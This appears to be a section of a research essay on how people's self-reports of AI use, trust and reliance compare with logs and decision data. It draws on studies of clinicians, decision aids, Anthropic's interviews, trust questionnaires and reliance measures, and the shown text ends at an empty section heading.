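Memory also distorts what people report. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews ways of finding out how people behave under risk. It notes that people are more likely to remember surprising, unique or negative experiences, and that they have trouble recalling the options they decided against. A screener is likely to remember the night she overrode a score of 19 and a child was hurt, and to forget forty evenings when she agreed with the score. If she relies on what comes to mind, she will probably overestimate how often she overrides the score. And if she cannot remember what she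 was going to recommend before she saw the score, she cannot say whether it changed her mind.

### Not wanting to say

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that make one look good to the listener. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two sources of flattering reports: impression management, in which people deliberately present themselves well, and self-deception, in which they see themselves too favorably. An anonymous questionnaire can reduce impression management but not self-deception, because people who have deceived themselves would give the same answer even if no one else saw it.

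Which answer looks good depends on the profession and on who is asking. Doctors and judges are trained and paid for their judgment, so saying that they usually accept a program's answer may sound like admitting that they are not needed. Liability can also lead them to understate their reliance, since a doctor who says "I went with the tool" may be admitting negligence. But a doctor whose hospital has just spent a lot on the tool may prefer to tell management that she uses it all the time. Researchers therefore cannot assume that practitioners always understate their reliance.

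The interviewer's position matters for the same reason. The Allegheny screeners who said they reported inaccurate scores were speaking to evaluators the county had hired. They may have told the truth, but a screener who never questioned a score would have had good reason to keep that from the evaluators, and less reason to keep it from a friend.

These are good reasons to expect bias, but they don't show how much there is. The most direct recent tests come from students and paid research participants, not from practitioners. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60 percent said they used AI themselves, but they put the figure for their peers at about 90 percent, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*. Since the students were one another's peers, the two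 figures should on average have been close. When the researchers showed the results to undergraduates in a second survey and asked for an explanation, the students largely mentioned shame and a fear of seeming incompetent.

The gap is large, and shame is a plausible reason for it. But students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, because they hear about it constantly and don't notice the people who never mention it. Asking about peers removes the embarrassment but requires students to guess about other people. The second survey can't show which explanation is right, because the students who cited shame were also giving an explanation that sounded plausible to them, much as the observers did in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment.

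In a *list experiment*, researchers give people a list of statements and ask only how many are true, so no one reveals an answer about any single statement. One randomly chosen group gets an extra, sensitive statement. If the average count is 1.20 without it and 1.34 with it, about 14 percent of people must have counted the sensitive statement as true.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 2,500 people on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. The sensitive statement was that they had used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. Of the 504 people chosen at random to be asked directly, 11.3 percent said yes. The other 1,996 were given two lists, one of which contained the statement, and their answers produced an estimate of 14.2 percent. The difference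 was not statistically significant.

This experiment provides no clear evidence that people were hiding their use of AI, but it can't rule out a modest amount of hiding. List experiments are imprecise, and the 95 percent confidence interval for this list estimate ran from 9.7 to 18.7 percent. The result may also depend on what people are asked to admit. The statement in this experiment covered permitted as well as forbidden use. A list experiment that asked students about cheating with chatbots produced almost three times the rate that direct questions did.

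Secrecy is only one reason people might underreport. In a separate group of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, Sehgal and colleagues found from chat histories that 68.4 percent had used it on at least one study. The groups differ, so the figures can't simply be subtracted. But a person who asked ChatGPT about one question two years ago may have forgotten, or may not think of it as "help". A list experiment corrects only for embarrassment, so it would miss this use, because she would answer no to the direct question and also leave the statement out of her count.

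### Self-rated skill

Many surveys have people rate how good they are at using AI, often on the assumption that those who rate themselves highly will use it better. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their test scores. The average correlation was .055, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −.047 to .156. A correlation of .055 means that self-ratings account for about 0.3 percent of the variation in test scores.

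A bad test is unlikely to be the whole explanation for a correlation this low. In one of the three studies, with 514 German-speaking adults, scores on the test correlated .58 with scores on another test of AI knowledge and only .04 with self-ratings. The two tests evidently measured something in common that the self-ratings missed.

These results still call for caution because all three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, and the largest reported a correlation and a p-value that are inconsistent with each other. Verí does not treat the result as an estimate for people in general. The tests also measured what people know about AI, not how well they use it. For evidence on use, Verí describes a study by Jin and colleagues in which scores on a 20-question test predicted performance on AI-supported tasks better than people's ratings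 of their own proficiency with ChatGPT.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), 116 French pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers recorded whether the pupils accepted poorly specified prompts, asked follow-up questions when an answer was inadequate, and judged the chatbot's answers correctly. Questionnaires about AI and about the pupils' awareness of their own thinking did not robustly predict this behavior or their final scores. But the AI questionnaire mostly covered attitudes, trust and usefulness, so this is better evidence about attitudes than about self-rated skill.

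None of these people were professionals using a tool from their own field. A radiologist who regularly learns biopsy results may judge her skill with a tool much more accurately than someone who never finds out whether the chatbot was right. Call screeners rarely get such clear feedback.

### General tendencies and single episodes

If people misremember particular decisions, interviewers might do better to ask what they generally do. Research on risk provides some evidence for this. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite work by Dohmen and colleagues with about 22,000 Germans, in which asking people how willing they were to take risks measured their overall attitude fairly reliably. Answers about smoking, traffic offences and choice of occupation also predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money.

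Ericsson and Simon give reasons to be wary of general questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" To answer, a person may have to piece together the episodes that come to mind most easily, which may not be typical. Her answer could still be accurate if she follows a fixed procedure and knows what it is. A screener who always opens the same three pages in the same order can probably say so, but she may have no such procedure for deciding how much a 16 should count.

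The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different standards for a good answer. A question about willingness to take risks works if people who say they are bold tend to act more boldly than people who say they are cautious, even if the answers don't show how often anyone takes a risk. Self-ratings of AI skill do badly even by that easier standard, so general questions are not automatically better.

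An answer about one episode is easier to check than an answer to a general question, but it is a poor basis for estimating what someone usually does, because the episode may have been unusual. If screeners who say they "usually go along with high scores" do so more often than their colleagues, their answers to the general question are enough to rank them correctly, but not to tell whether "usually" means 60 percent of the time or 95.

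## How much people say they use AI and how much they do

Researchers have tested whether people accurately report how much they do something, and whether those who report doing it more actually do it more. Most of this research has been on habits older than AI use, such as following medical guidelines, looking at a phone and working on an office computer.

### Clinicians and guidelines

For *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines* (1999), Adams, Soumerai and colleagues searched the medical literature from 1980 to 1996 for studies of whether clinicians followed official recommendations, such as those on cancer screening. They found 326. By the mid-1990s, about four in ten such studies relied entirely on what clinicians said. Only ten of the 326 had both self-reports and comparable evidence such as patient charts, billing data, prescriptions or visits by actors posing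 as patients.

The ten studies measured adherence as the share of eligible patients who received a service. If a doctor says that 80 of 100 eligible patients get a mammogram and the charts show 53, she has overstated her adherence by 27 percentage points. The median gap across the studies' 37 comparisons was also 27 points, and clinicians reported more adherence than the other evidence showed in 32 of them. Adams and colleagues point out that this gap is larger than the improvement many programmes to promote guidelines achieve. A hospital that evaluated such a programme by questionnaire could therefore mistake a change in doctors' answers for a change in their practice.

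Charts have errors too, and a doctor may examine a patient's breasts without recording it, which would make her honest answer look inflated. But one of the studies, on how pharmacists treated childhood diarrhoea, used simulated patients and drug sales, and the pharmacists still overstated their adherence on all four measures. Simple forgetting is also an unlikely explanation, because it should make clinicians report too little, and random errors in estimating should go in both directions. Clinicians could report too much if they remembered a service as more recent than it was, but Adams and colleagues note that the effect of this on self-reports still needed study.

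Adams and colleagues suspect that clinicians gave the answers they thought they ought to give. Two of the five exceptions fit this idea, because they came from general practitioners who were thought not to know the guidelines and so would not have known which answer would look good. The other three came from a single study of sexually transmitted diseases. Two exceptions are weak evidence, though, and the ten studies could not distinguish a wish to look good from a wish to please the interviewer.

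### Phones and office computers

Unlike clinicians with a guideline, most people have no right answer to aim for when asked how long they spend on their phones, and their errors are less consistent than clinicians'.

In a review in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that had both logs and self-reports of people's digital media use, mostly on phones. Of 49 comparisons of averages, the reported average was within 5 percent of the logged one in only three, too high in 23 and too low in 23. Overall, reported use was 21 percent higher than logged use, but the confidence interval ran from 6 percent too low to 54 percent too high, so the studies don't establish that people usually exaggerate.

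People were not very good at ranking themselves either. Across 44 studies, reported and logged use correlated at .38, so the reports account for about 14 percent of the variation in the logs. If both measures followed a bell curve and you picked two people at random, the one who reported more use would be the heavier user about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The results behind this average differed a lot from study to study, and Parry and colleagues could not explain why. Neither the type of question nor the method of logging accounted for the differences. They also warn that some logs count an app running in the background as active use. Self-reports may be hard to correct, because several of the studies they cite found that the size of a person's error depended on how much she used the medium, and one found that it depended on her well-being. If happy and unhappy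 people report different amounts of phone use, the difference may therefore come from errors in their reports rather than from how much they use their phones.

The size of the gap between reported and logged use can depend heavily on what the log counts. In *Biases in Retrospective Self-Reports of Time Use*, Collopy (1996) found that 401 managers and professionals reported using their computers for an average of 3.9 hours a day. Monitoring software recorded 2.7 hours of interactive use, well below what they reported, but 4.0 hours of being connected, which almost matched their average. They may have meant all the time they spent at the computer, including reading and thinking.

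### Why reported opinions seem to predict reported use

Many studies of workplace software rely on the *technology acceptance model*, which holds that people use a system if they find it useful and easy to use. Researchers typically test the model with a questionnaire about both the system and the respondent's use of it. Straub, Limayem and Karahanna-Evaristo (1995), in *Measuring System Usage*, added computer records of use. Reported and recorded use did not appear to be closely related, though the researchers had expected them to be. People's opinions of the system were related to their reported use, but distinctly less to their recorded use.

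This could happen if the same habit of answering affects both parts of the questionnaire. Take a simplified case:

- reported usefulness = U + h
- reported use = A + h

Here U is what a person really thinks of the tool, A is how much she actually uses it, and h is her readiness to give positive answers. Suppose the three are unrelated and vary equally from person to person. Reported opinion and reported use will still correlate at .50, because both include h. If the researcher replaces reported use with an accurate log of A, the correlation falls to zero.

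In this example, reported use also correlates at .71 with actual use, much higher than the .38 that Parry and colleagues found. So a survey can measure use fairly well and still show a relationship between opinion and use that doesn't exist. Besides a flattering manner, h could also represent a tendency to infer use from opinion. Someone who can't remember how often she opened a program may reason that she likes it and so must use it a lot.

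Straub and colleagues did not conclude that the research supporting the model was an artefact of questionnaires, though they were tempted to, because other explanations were possible. One is that the computer records were a poor measure of the kind of use that matters. Errors in a log weaken its correlation with everything else, including opinions that do affect use. We therefore can't tell from the contrast they found how much of the usual correlation is spurious, but it does show that a questionnaire alone isn't enough to find out.

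Many tests of the technology acceptance model don't measure even reported use. Brereton, Kitchenham and colleagues (2010) note in *Does the technology acceptance model predict actual use?* that researchers usually test the model against people's *intention* to use a system. If a hospital surveys its doctors and finds that those who consider an AI tool useful also intend to use it, it has found a correlation between two attitudes. Spending its budget on persuading the other doctors that the tool is useful would be risky, because the survey gives little reason to think they would then use it more often.

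### A decision aid with a survey and a log

A case from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota is closer to AI-assisted decisions. Primary-care clinicians there had two electronic aids for discussing treatment with patients, one about statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) and one about diabetes medication. Neither was described as AI, but the statin aid took data from the patient's record and displayed an estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, much as a screening tool displays a score.

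In *Exploring differences in the use of the statin choice decision aid*, Ballard, Kessler and colleagues (2017) sent a survey to all 262 clinicians, and 105 answered. They also counted how often each clinician opened the aids through links in the medical record, from six months before the survey went out to six months after.

| | Statin aid | Diabetes aid |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents who reported routine use | 80.6% | 28.4% |
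| Respondents who opened the link at least once in 12 months | 62.3% | 15.2% |
| All 262 clinicians who opened it at least once | 51.1% | 9.1% |
| Total openings by respondents in 12 months | 915 | 25 |

The gap between the first two rows is about 18 points for the statin aid and 13 for the diabetes aid. Comparing the survey with the log for all 262 clinicians would give larger gaps, but partly because of who answered. Clinicians who did not answer used the aids less. The figures imply that about 44 percent of them opened the statin aid, compared with 62 percent of respondents, so the survey would have overestimated use in the practice as a whole even if every answer had been honest.

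Counting one opening of a link per year as "routine" use is also generous. Roughly 30 respondents said they routinely used the diabetes aid, yet all the respondents together opened it only 25 times in the year. This gap doesn't establish that respondents exaggerated. Ballard and colleagues label the survey figure "routinely used" in one place and describe it as use in another, so some clinicians may have meant only that they had ever used the aid. More than 40 percent of answers about each aid showed that the clinician didn't know about the link in the record. Both aids also had public web pages, and the log would not have recorded visits to those.

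Only 21.8 percent of the clinicians said they went through all the topics in the statin aid with patients, as its designers intended, while 60.3 percent said they discussed only the topics they themselves found relevant. The log could not have recorded this. Since the aid was meant to involve patients in the decision, the number of times a clinician opened it would have been a poor measure of whether she used it for that purpose.

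### Anthropic's interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a comparison of what people said about AI with records of its use (Anthropic, 2025). The company had built a program, run by Claude, that interviewed 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. Of these, 1,000 came from a wide range of jobs, 125 were scientists and 125 did creative work. All were recruited through platforms that pay people for small online tasks, though each had another main occupation.

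Anthropic divides AI use into *augmentation*, where a person and the AI work on a task together, and *automation*, where the AI does the task directly. In the interviews, 65 percent of participants described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35 percent as automation. In Anthropic's most recent analysis of Claude conversations, 47 percent of tasks were augmentation and 49 percent automation, with the rest unclassified.

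The whole gap can appear even if nobody exaggerates how much they contribute, because the first figure counts people and the second counts tasks. For example, suppose that 65 out of 100 workers always work together with AI and do ten tasks a week each, which makes 650 tasks. The other 35 always hand the task over and, because this is quicker, do 20 a week each, which makes 700. Then 65 percent of the workers use AI mainly for augmentation, but only 48 percent of the tasks are augmentation.

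The two figures also describe different people. Anthropic gives five possible explanations for the gap:

- The interviewees may have differed from the Claude users in the earlier analysis.
- People may revise Claude's output after the conversation ends, so that what looks like automation in the record is really collaboration.
- They may use other companies' AI for different tasks.
- What they say about how they work with AI may differ from what they do.
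- They may see their use as more collaborative than the pattern of their conversations suggests.

The last of these partly depends on definitions. In a later report, Anthropic explains that it counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an instruction and leaves Claude to carry it out, and also if the user asks Claude to edit an email and then asks for a more casual version. Someone who did the second could reasonably call it working together.

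Anthropic sometimes claims more than its data support. It writes in a caption that professionals described their use as 65 percent augmentative, as though each person had estimated a share of their tasks. In its list of limitations, it says that the interviews revealed "key discrepancies" with real usage data. To show a discrepancy, the two sets of data would have to cover the same people, or at least the same population, and use the same unit of measurement.

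The interviews contain a more direct sign that people's general descriptions can be unreliable. All 125 creative workers said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many described occasions when AI had made the creative decisions. One artist described the split as 60 percent AI and 40 percent their own ideas, and a musician hated to admit that a plug-in had most of the control. But people can want control and still lose it, and these admissions are self-reports, like the answers to Snow's written cases.

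### Linking a survey to people's sessions

Anthropic then launched its Economic Index Survey in April 2026 and, using methods meant to protect privacy, linked the answers of about 9,700 respondents to their own conversations with Claude from mid-May to early June. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person and left out anyone with fewer than five. This removes the problem of comparing two different groups, at least for questions about Claude use.

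The published results, however, mainly compare two measures for each occupation. *Reported exposure*, as Anthropic calls it, is the share of their work tasks that respondents said AI could do entirely on its own today. *Observed exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that people are already seen doing with Claude. The two rose and fell together across occupations, but reported exposure was consistently higher.

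Reported exposure could be higher than observed exposure even if every answer were correct, because the two measure different things. An accountant may rightly believe that AI could do half her work while her firm forbids her to use it. Her answer also covers any AI, while observed exposure covers only Claude, and it concerns her own job, which includes only some of the tasks that accountants do. Anthropic mentions this last difference and adds that the survey disproportionately reached people who use AI more. Yet its discussion section concludes that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for". It bases this on their saying that AI *can* do more of their work than Anthropic has observed, which is not evidence of how much they use it.

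In the linked data, people who handed over whole tasks to Claude in a larger share of their sessions also thought AI could do more of their work. Delegation was measured from records, which avoids the problem of asking about opinions and conduct on the same questionnaire. The result doesn't establish which came first. Anthropic notes that people may learn what AI can do by delegating to it, or may delegate because they already believe it can do the work.

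Anthropic could use the same link to test self-reports directly, by asking people how often they hand over a whole task and comparing each answer with that person's sessions. It would need more sessions per person to do this well, because sampling error would account for some of the apparent misreporting. If someone delegates in half her sessions, a random sample of 20 will typically miss her true share by about 11 percentage points, and a sample of five by about 22. The respondents were also far from typical workers. About 30 percent had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of employed Americans, and only 12 percent of the linked sample were women.

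### What people count as use

Even the answers to a simple question about frequency can be hard to interpret. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) analysed 98 interviews at a software company, in which staff rated their use of AI from 0 to 5. Ten teams used forms on which 5 meant "most working days", and 55.4 percent of their respondents chose 4 or 5. The eleventh team's form labelled 5 "More times / Days", apparently meaning several times a day, and 93.9 percent chose 4 or 5.

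The stricter label should, if anything, have lowered the second figure. The eleventh team may have used AI more, or its members may have looked at the numbers and ignored the labels. Verì had no logs to check against and does not treat the gap as a measured difference in behaviour. On both forms 0 meant "rarely", so a person who never used AI and one who used it every few months could both answer 0. Pooling all 98 interviews gives 68.4 percent, but this combines answers from two scales.

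Some people also use AI through colleagues. Sahni and Chilton (2025), in *Beyond Training*, interviewed ten users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. They sought people who used it at least a few times a week, but one senior manager reported using it monthly and delegated most Copilot tasks to two executive assistants. If the assistants work from their own accounts, the manager's log will show almost no use, although AI may shape much of the work the manager receives. Many of the ten also felt that they underused Copilot. Sahni and Chilton propose checking this against usage data, because some may have been using it effectively without realising.

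### Hidden use

Some people who use AI at work keep quiet about it. In Anthropic's interviews, 69 percent of the general sample mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work, and 70 percent of the creative workers mentioned trying to manage what their peers thought. A fact-checker who had said nothing when a colleague announced that they hated AI told the interviewer, "I don't tell anyone my process." A salesperson said colleagues could recognise AI-written emails and thought slightly less of the senders.

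These percentages don't measure how many people hide their use. A person can mention stigma because she has seen it directed at someone else, or to say that she ignores it. People who hide something from colleagues may also still tell researchers about it. The fact-checker told an interviewer something no colleague knew, knowing that Anthropic would publish the transcript for research. Anyone unwilling to tell even the interviewer would not be counted as hiding anything.

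How researchers should look for undisclosed AI use depends on whom people are hiding it from. If people hide it only from colleagues, an outside survey may be fairly accurate while a manager's impression of the team is badly wrong. If they also hide it from researchers, a better survey method might reveal some of the hidden use. Sehgal and colleagues tried this in a list experiment with paid research participants and found no clear evidence of hiding. That result may not apply to an office, where people who admit to using AI can lose a colleague's respect.

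The interviewer's employer could also affect what people report. At Verì's software company, an employee conducted all the interviews. Of the 65 people whose form asked about the company's AI policy, 41 were not aware of one and 18 knew of one but were unclear about the details. Among the 36 who reported the most frequent use, 31 gave one of these two answers, so uncertainty about the rules evidently did not stop everyone from telling a colleague about their use. The interviews cannot show how many of those who reported little use were understating it out of caution.

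## Reported trust and actual reliance

A clinician can open an AI tool for every patient without ever changing a decision because of it, so even an accurate count of her use is a poor measure of her reliance. Researchers studying reliance often ask people how much they trust the tool. Several experiments have recorded both the answers and the decisions, which makes it possible to check how closely reported trust matches actual reliance.

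### What trust questionnaires ask

Most trust questionnaires list statements about a system and ask people how strongly they agree with each. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave ten statements to people who had just used an AI system to check factual claims. Four of them were:

- "The AI system is competent and effective in fact-checking claims"
- "I would characterise the AI system as honest"
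- "The AI system is NOT truthful in providing information to me"
- "I would not hesitate to use the information the AI system supplied to me"

People answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the ten answers added up to a score between 10 and 50. The statement about not being truthful is reverse-scored, so the researcher subtracts the answer from 6 to make disagreement count as trust. Reverse-scoring is meant to offset the habit of agreeing with everything, but only two of the ten statements are reverse-scored, so a person who answered 5 to every statement would still score 42.

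The score also combines beliefs about the system's competence and honesty with willingness to use its information without hesitation, which is closer to an intention. Someone who thinks the system is excellent but wouldn't act on it can score 34, and so can someone who has doubts but would use it anyway.

Other researchers use much shorter measures of trust. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, used one statement, "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food." Two papers that both report "trust" may therefore have measured rather different attitudes.

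### Four measures of reliance

Researchers calculate reliance from decisions, and they have several ways to do it.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions |
| Switch rate | Changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases in which the person first disagreed with it |
| Overreliance | Wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations |
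| Weight of advice | (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial) |

Weight of advice measures how much a person relies on advice when the decision is a number. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of a stroke at 20 percent, the tool gives 60 percent, and she settles on 30. Her weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.25, so she moved a quarter of the way towards the tool's figure. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. If she had moved away from the tool's figure, to 10 percent, the weight would have been −0.25. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, lists a version that drops the minus signs. It gives 0.25 in both cases, so it measures how far she moved but not in which direction. Neither version works if the tool's figure equals her first estimate, because the formula would then divide by zero.

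The agreement rate is the easiest measure to collect and to misread. Suppose a radiologist's final decisions match the AI's in 85 of 100 cases. How much she relied on the AI depends on what she thought in each case before she saw its answer.

| Cases in which she first agreed | Cases in which she switched | Final matches | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 of 20 | 85 | 25% |
| 40 | 45 of 60 | 85 | 75% |

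The AI changed 5 of her decisions in the first row and 45 in the second. If she never abandons an answer that the AI shares, the three rates are related by a simple formula:

agreement rate = m + (1 − m) × s

Here m is the share of cases in which she agreed from the start, and s is her switch rate. Both 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 and 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 equal 0.85, so a hospital that recorded only her final decisions couldn't tell which row describes her.

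Campagner and colleagues analysed four medical studies in which 330 clinicians made more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81 percent of cases, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied a good deal. It was greatest for X-rays, while clinicians reading MRI scans tended to stay with their first answer.

A high switch rate can be a good sign. If the AI was right in all 45 cases in which the radiologist switched, she used it very well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments by Raees and Papangelis (2026), describes two measures that account for who was right. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those in which she was first wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which she kept her answer, out of those in which she was first right and the AI was wrong. Say the AI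 was right in 40 of the radiologist's 60 disagreements with it, and she was right in the other 20. If she switched in 35 of the 40 and 10 of the 20, her relative AI reliance is 87.5 percent and her relative self-reliance is 50 percent. She takes good advice readily but gives up half of her own correct answers when the AI contradicts them.

The usual formula for overreliance can't show whether people actually relied on the AI, because it also counts cases in which the person and the AI made the same mistake independently. If a radiologist misses a tumour and the tool then misses it too, the formula counts this as overreliance, although the tool at most reassured her.

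### How closely trust and reliance correlate

For *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people online, of whom 298 finished, and asked them to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants saw the grades, family background and fee payments of 15 students and decided whether each was on track to graduate or likely to drop out. They also saw an AI system's prediction for each student. The researchers had prepared these predictions in advance and made four of the 15 wrong, so that the system would be about as accurate as the participants. Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the prediction. About half saw an explanation listing the three facts about the student that best fitted the prediction. At the end, everyone filled in a trust questionnaire.

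Participants agreed with the AI in 73 percent of cases. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answer switched to it in 35 percent of the cases where the two differed. Trust correlated at .25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate. If trust and agreement both followed a bell curve, then in about 58 percent of random pairs of participants, the one who trusted the AI more would also agree with it more.

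Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are distinct. They may well be right, but a correlation of .25 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because 15 decisions are too few to measure a person's reliance precisely. If all the students' cases had been equally easy to agree on, chance alone would have given the agreement rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual standard deviation was 12.5. Even a perfect measure of people's tendency to follow the AI would then have correlated with their agreement rates at only about .41. The true limit is higher because some cases were easier to agree on than others, but the correlation between trust and the underlying tendency could still be a good deal stronger than .25. The low correlation matters most to someone who wants to use a trust score to predict what a particular person will do over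 the next few decisions.

The experiment also showed that measuring reliance can change it. Researchers can't calculate a switch rate unless people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had them do so. Spillner and colleagues expected this to make people more careful, because a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had found that it reduced overreliance, but it raised the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 58 percent. Switch rates may therefore not describe people who see the AI's answer straight away.

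Warren and colleagues found a stronger correlation, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They had 208 people assess eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and was wrong about half of them. Participants could open two pieces of evidence and then chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a control group saw neither. Across all 208 people, trust correlated at .425 with how often they used the AI's verdict. But within the three groups, the paper reports correlations of −.17, −.35 and −.35, which would mean that people who trusted the AI more used its verdict less often.

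Combining the groups could turn negative correlations into a positive one only if one group trusted the AI far more than another and also used it far more. These groups were close together. Their average trust scores were 32.0, 33.4 and 33.9 out of 50, and they used the AI's verdict 54, 52 and 58 percent of the time. With differences this small, three negative correlations can't produce a positive one, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. Misprinted minus signs alone wouldn't explain the discrepancy, because the combined correlation could then be no higher than about .36.

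Warren and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but another of their results suggests a possible cause. They report a correlation of −.29 between trust and how often people based their decisions on the evidence, and the three puzzling figures also average −.29. Those figures may belong to the analysis of evidence and have ended up in the wrong sentence, though only the data could confirm this. The .425 is more believable because it matches the regression result reported beside it, but it is still uncertain.

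If .425 is right, the wording of the questionnaire may partly explain why it is higher than .25. Several of Warren and colleagues' statements were about feeling comfortable acting on the AI's information, which is close to the choice participants had just made eight times. Both experiments also measured trust after the decisions. People who have repeatedly followed an AI may conclude that they trust it, so even a strong correlation wouldn't establish that trust had guided their decisions.

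### An assistant that people distrusted and followed

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer to a question they had been very unsure about. Students were told the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second.

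Afterwards the students rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the advisor's advice in a real situation. The table compares these ratings with the share of students who adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Advisor's record | Rating, with feedback | Followed | Rating, no feedback | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 95% | 4.5 | 90% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 80% | 3.9 | 88% |
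| Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% | 3.9 | 89% |

One group of 37 students had seen the advisor fail four times in a row. In the fifth conversation, 61 percent of them still took its advice, yet afterwards the group rated it 2.5 out of 7 on average. The advisor always disagreed with them in that conversation, so the 61 percent includes only students who changed their answer to follow it.

The contrast is less extreme than it sounds. These students were so unsure of their answers that Jones and colleagues expected about 40 percent of them to switch by chance, so the advisor's real effect was nearer 20 percentage points than 60. The rating was also about a real situation, whereas the students had nothing to lose by getting a quiz question wrong. A person can also distrust an advisor and still find a particular argument convincing, and for about half the students, the advisor's last argument was for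 the correct answer.

A third experiment shows that people's confidence in their own answers matters a great deal. This time the fifth conversation was about a question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. Among students who had received feedback, an advisor that had always been wrong now persuaded only 21 percent, while one that had always been right persuaded 67 percent. So distrust may have little effect on a practitioner's decision when she has no firm opinion, which is often when she consults a tool.

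The form of the advice also mattered. In the third experiment, 17 percent of the students who saw only a line stating the answer adopted it, compared with 42 percent of those who talked to the advisor. A call screener's tool shows a number without a conversation, so the gap between her distrust and her conduct could well be smaller.

### When ratings do follow reliance

In the column for students with feedback, the advisors rank in the same order on ratings and on behaviour. The advisor that was always right got the highest rating and persuaded the most people, and the one that was always wrong came last on both. In a fourth experiment, people rated language models as more reliable than human advisors, and the models persuaded them 83 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the humans. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's ratings mostly tracked their reliance.

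This is compatible with the weak correlations because it concerns group averages. If 40 people rate one assistant and 40 rate another, their personal habits of answering largely cancel out, and the difference between the assistants remains. A hospital could often learn from average ratings which of two tools its doctors rely on more, provided the doctors find out how their cases turned out. It couldn't use the same ratings to identify doctors who rely on a tool too much. It also couldn't convert an average of 2.5 into the percentage of decisions in which doctors rely on the tool, since that depends on how hard the cases are and how sure the doctors feel.

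Without feedback, even the group averages became less informative. Students estimated that the advisor that was always right had made fewer mistakes than the other two, yet all three persuaded them about equally often. Jones and colleagues point out that where ratings and behaviour differed, the ratings were generally more sensitive to the advisor's quality. A researcher who had only the questionnaires would have wrongly concluded that students who noticed bad advice were also adjusting to it.

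### "Explanations raise trust"

Designers often add explanations to an AI tool hoping that people will trust it more, and they often measure that trust with a questionnaire. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the effect of explanations on trust depended on when people saw the AI's prediction. Trust was higher with explanations than without among people who had to decide before seeing the prediction (3.34 out of 5 versus 3.20), but lower among people who saw it immediately (3.09 versus 3.25). Explanations had no reliable effect on how often people agreed with the AI or accepted its mistakes. A company that measured trust in only one of these arrangements could conclude that explanations raise it or that they lower it, without learning whether they affect reliance.

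Participants in Warren and colleagues' study rated explanations as more helpful than a bare restatement of the AI's verdict and said they used them more. But explanations had no detectable effect on participants' trust or on how often they used the AI's verdict. This may be partly because almost everyone opened at least some of the evidence, which gave them another way to check the AI.

Buçinca and colleagues found that people can prefer the explanation that helps them less. Participants looked at pictures of 24 meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. An AI system recommended an answer and was wrong about a quarter of the meals. For half the meals it listed the main ingredients it recognised, and for the rest it showed four similar meals with known fat content. Participants trusted and liked the AI more when it listed ingredients, but they were better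 at spotting its mistakes when it showed similar meals.

The researchers had also tried an easier test, common in this field, in which people predict what the AI will decide instead of making the decision themselves. In that test, the preference reversed and people trusted the similar meals more. A designer who relied on it would have picked the better explanation by luck, then found that users trusted it less once they had real decisions to make.

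Explanations may still be useful, but a rise in trust is not evidence that people make better decisions, because more trust is good only if the advice deserves it. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations concealed the bias as when truthful ones revealed it.

### Two answers from one questionnaire

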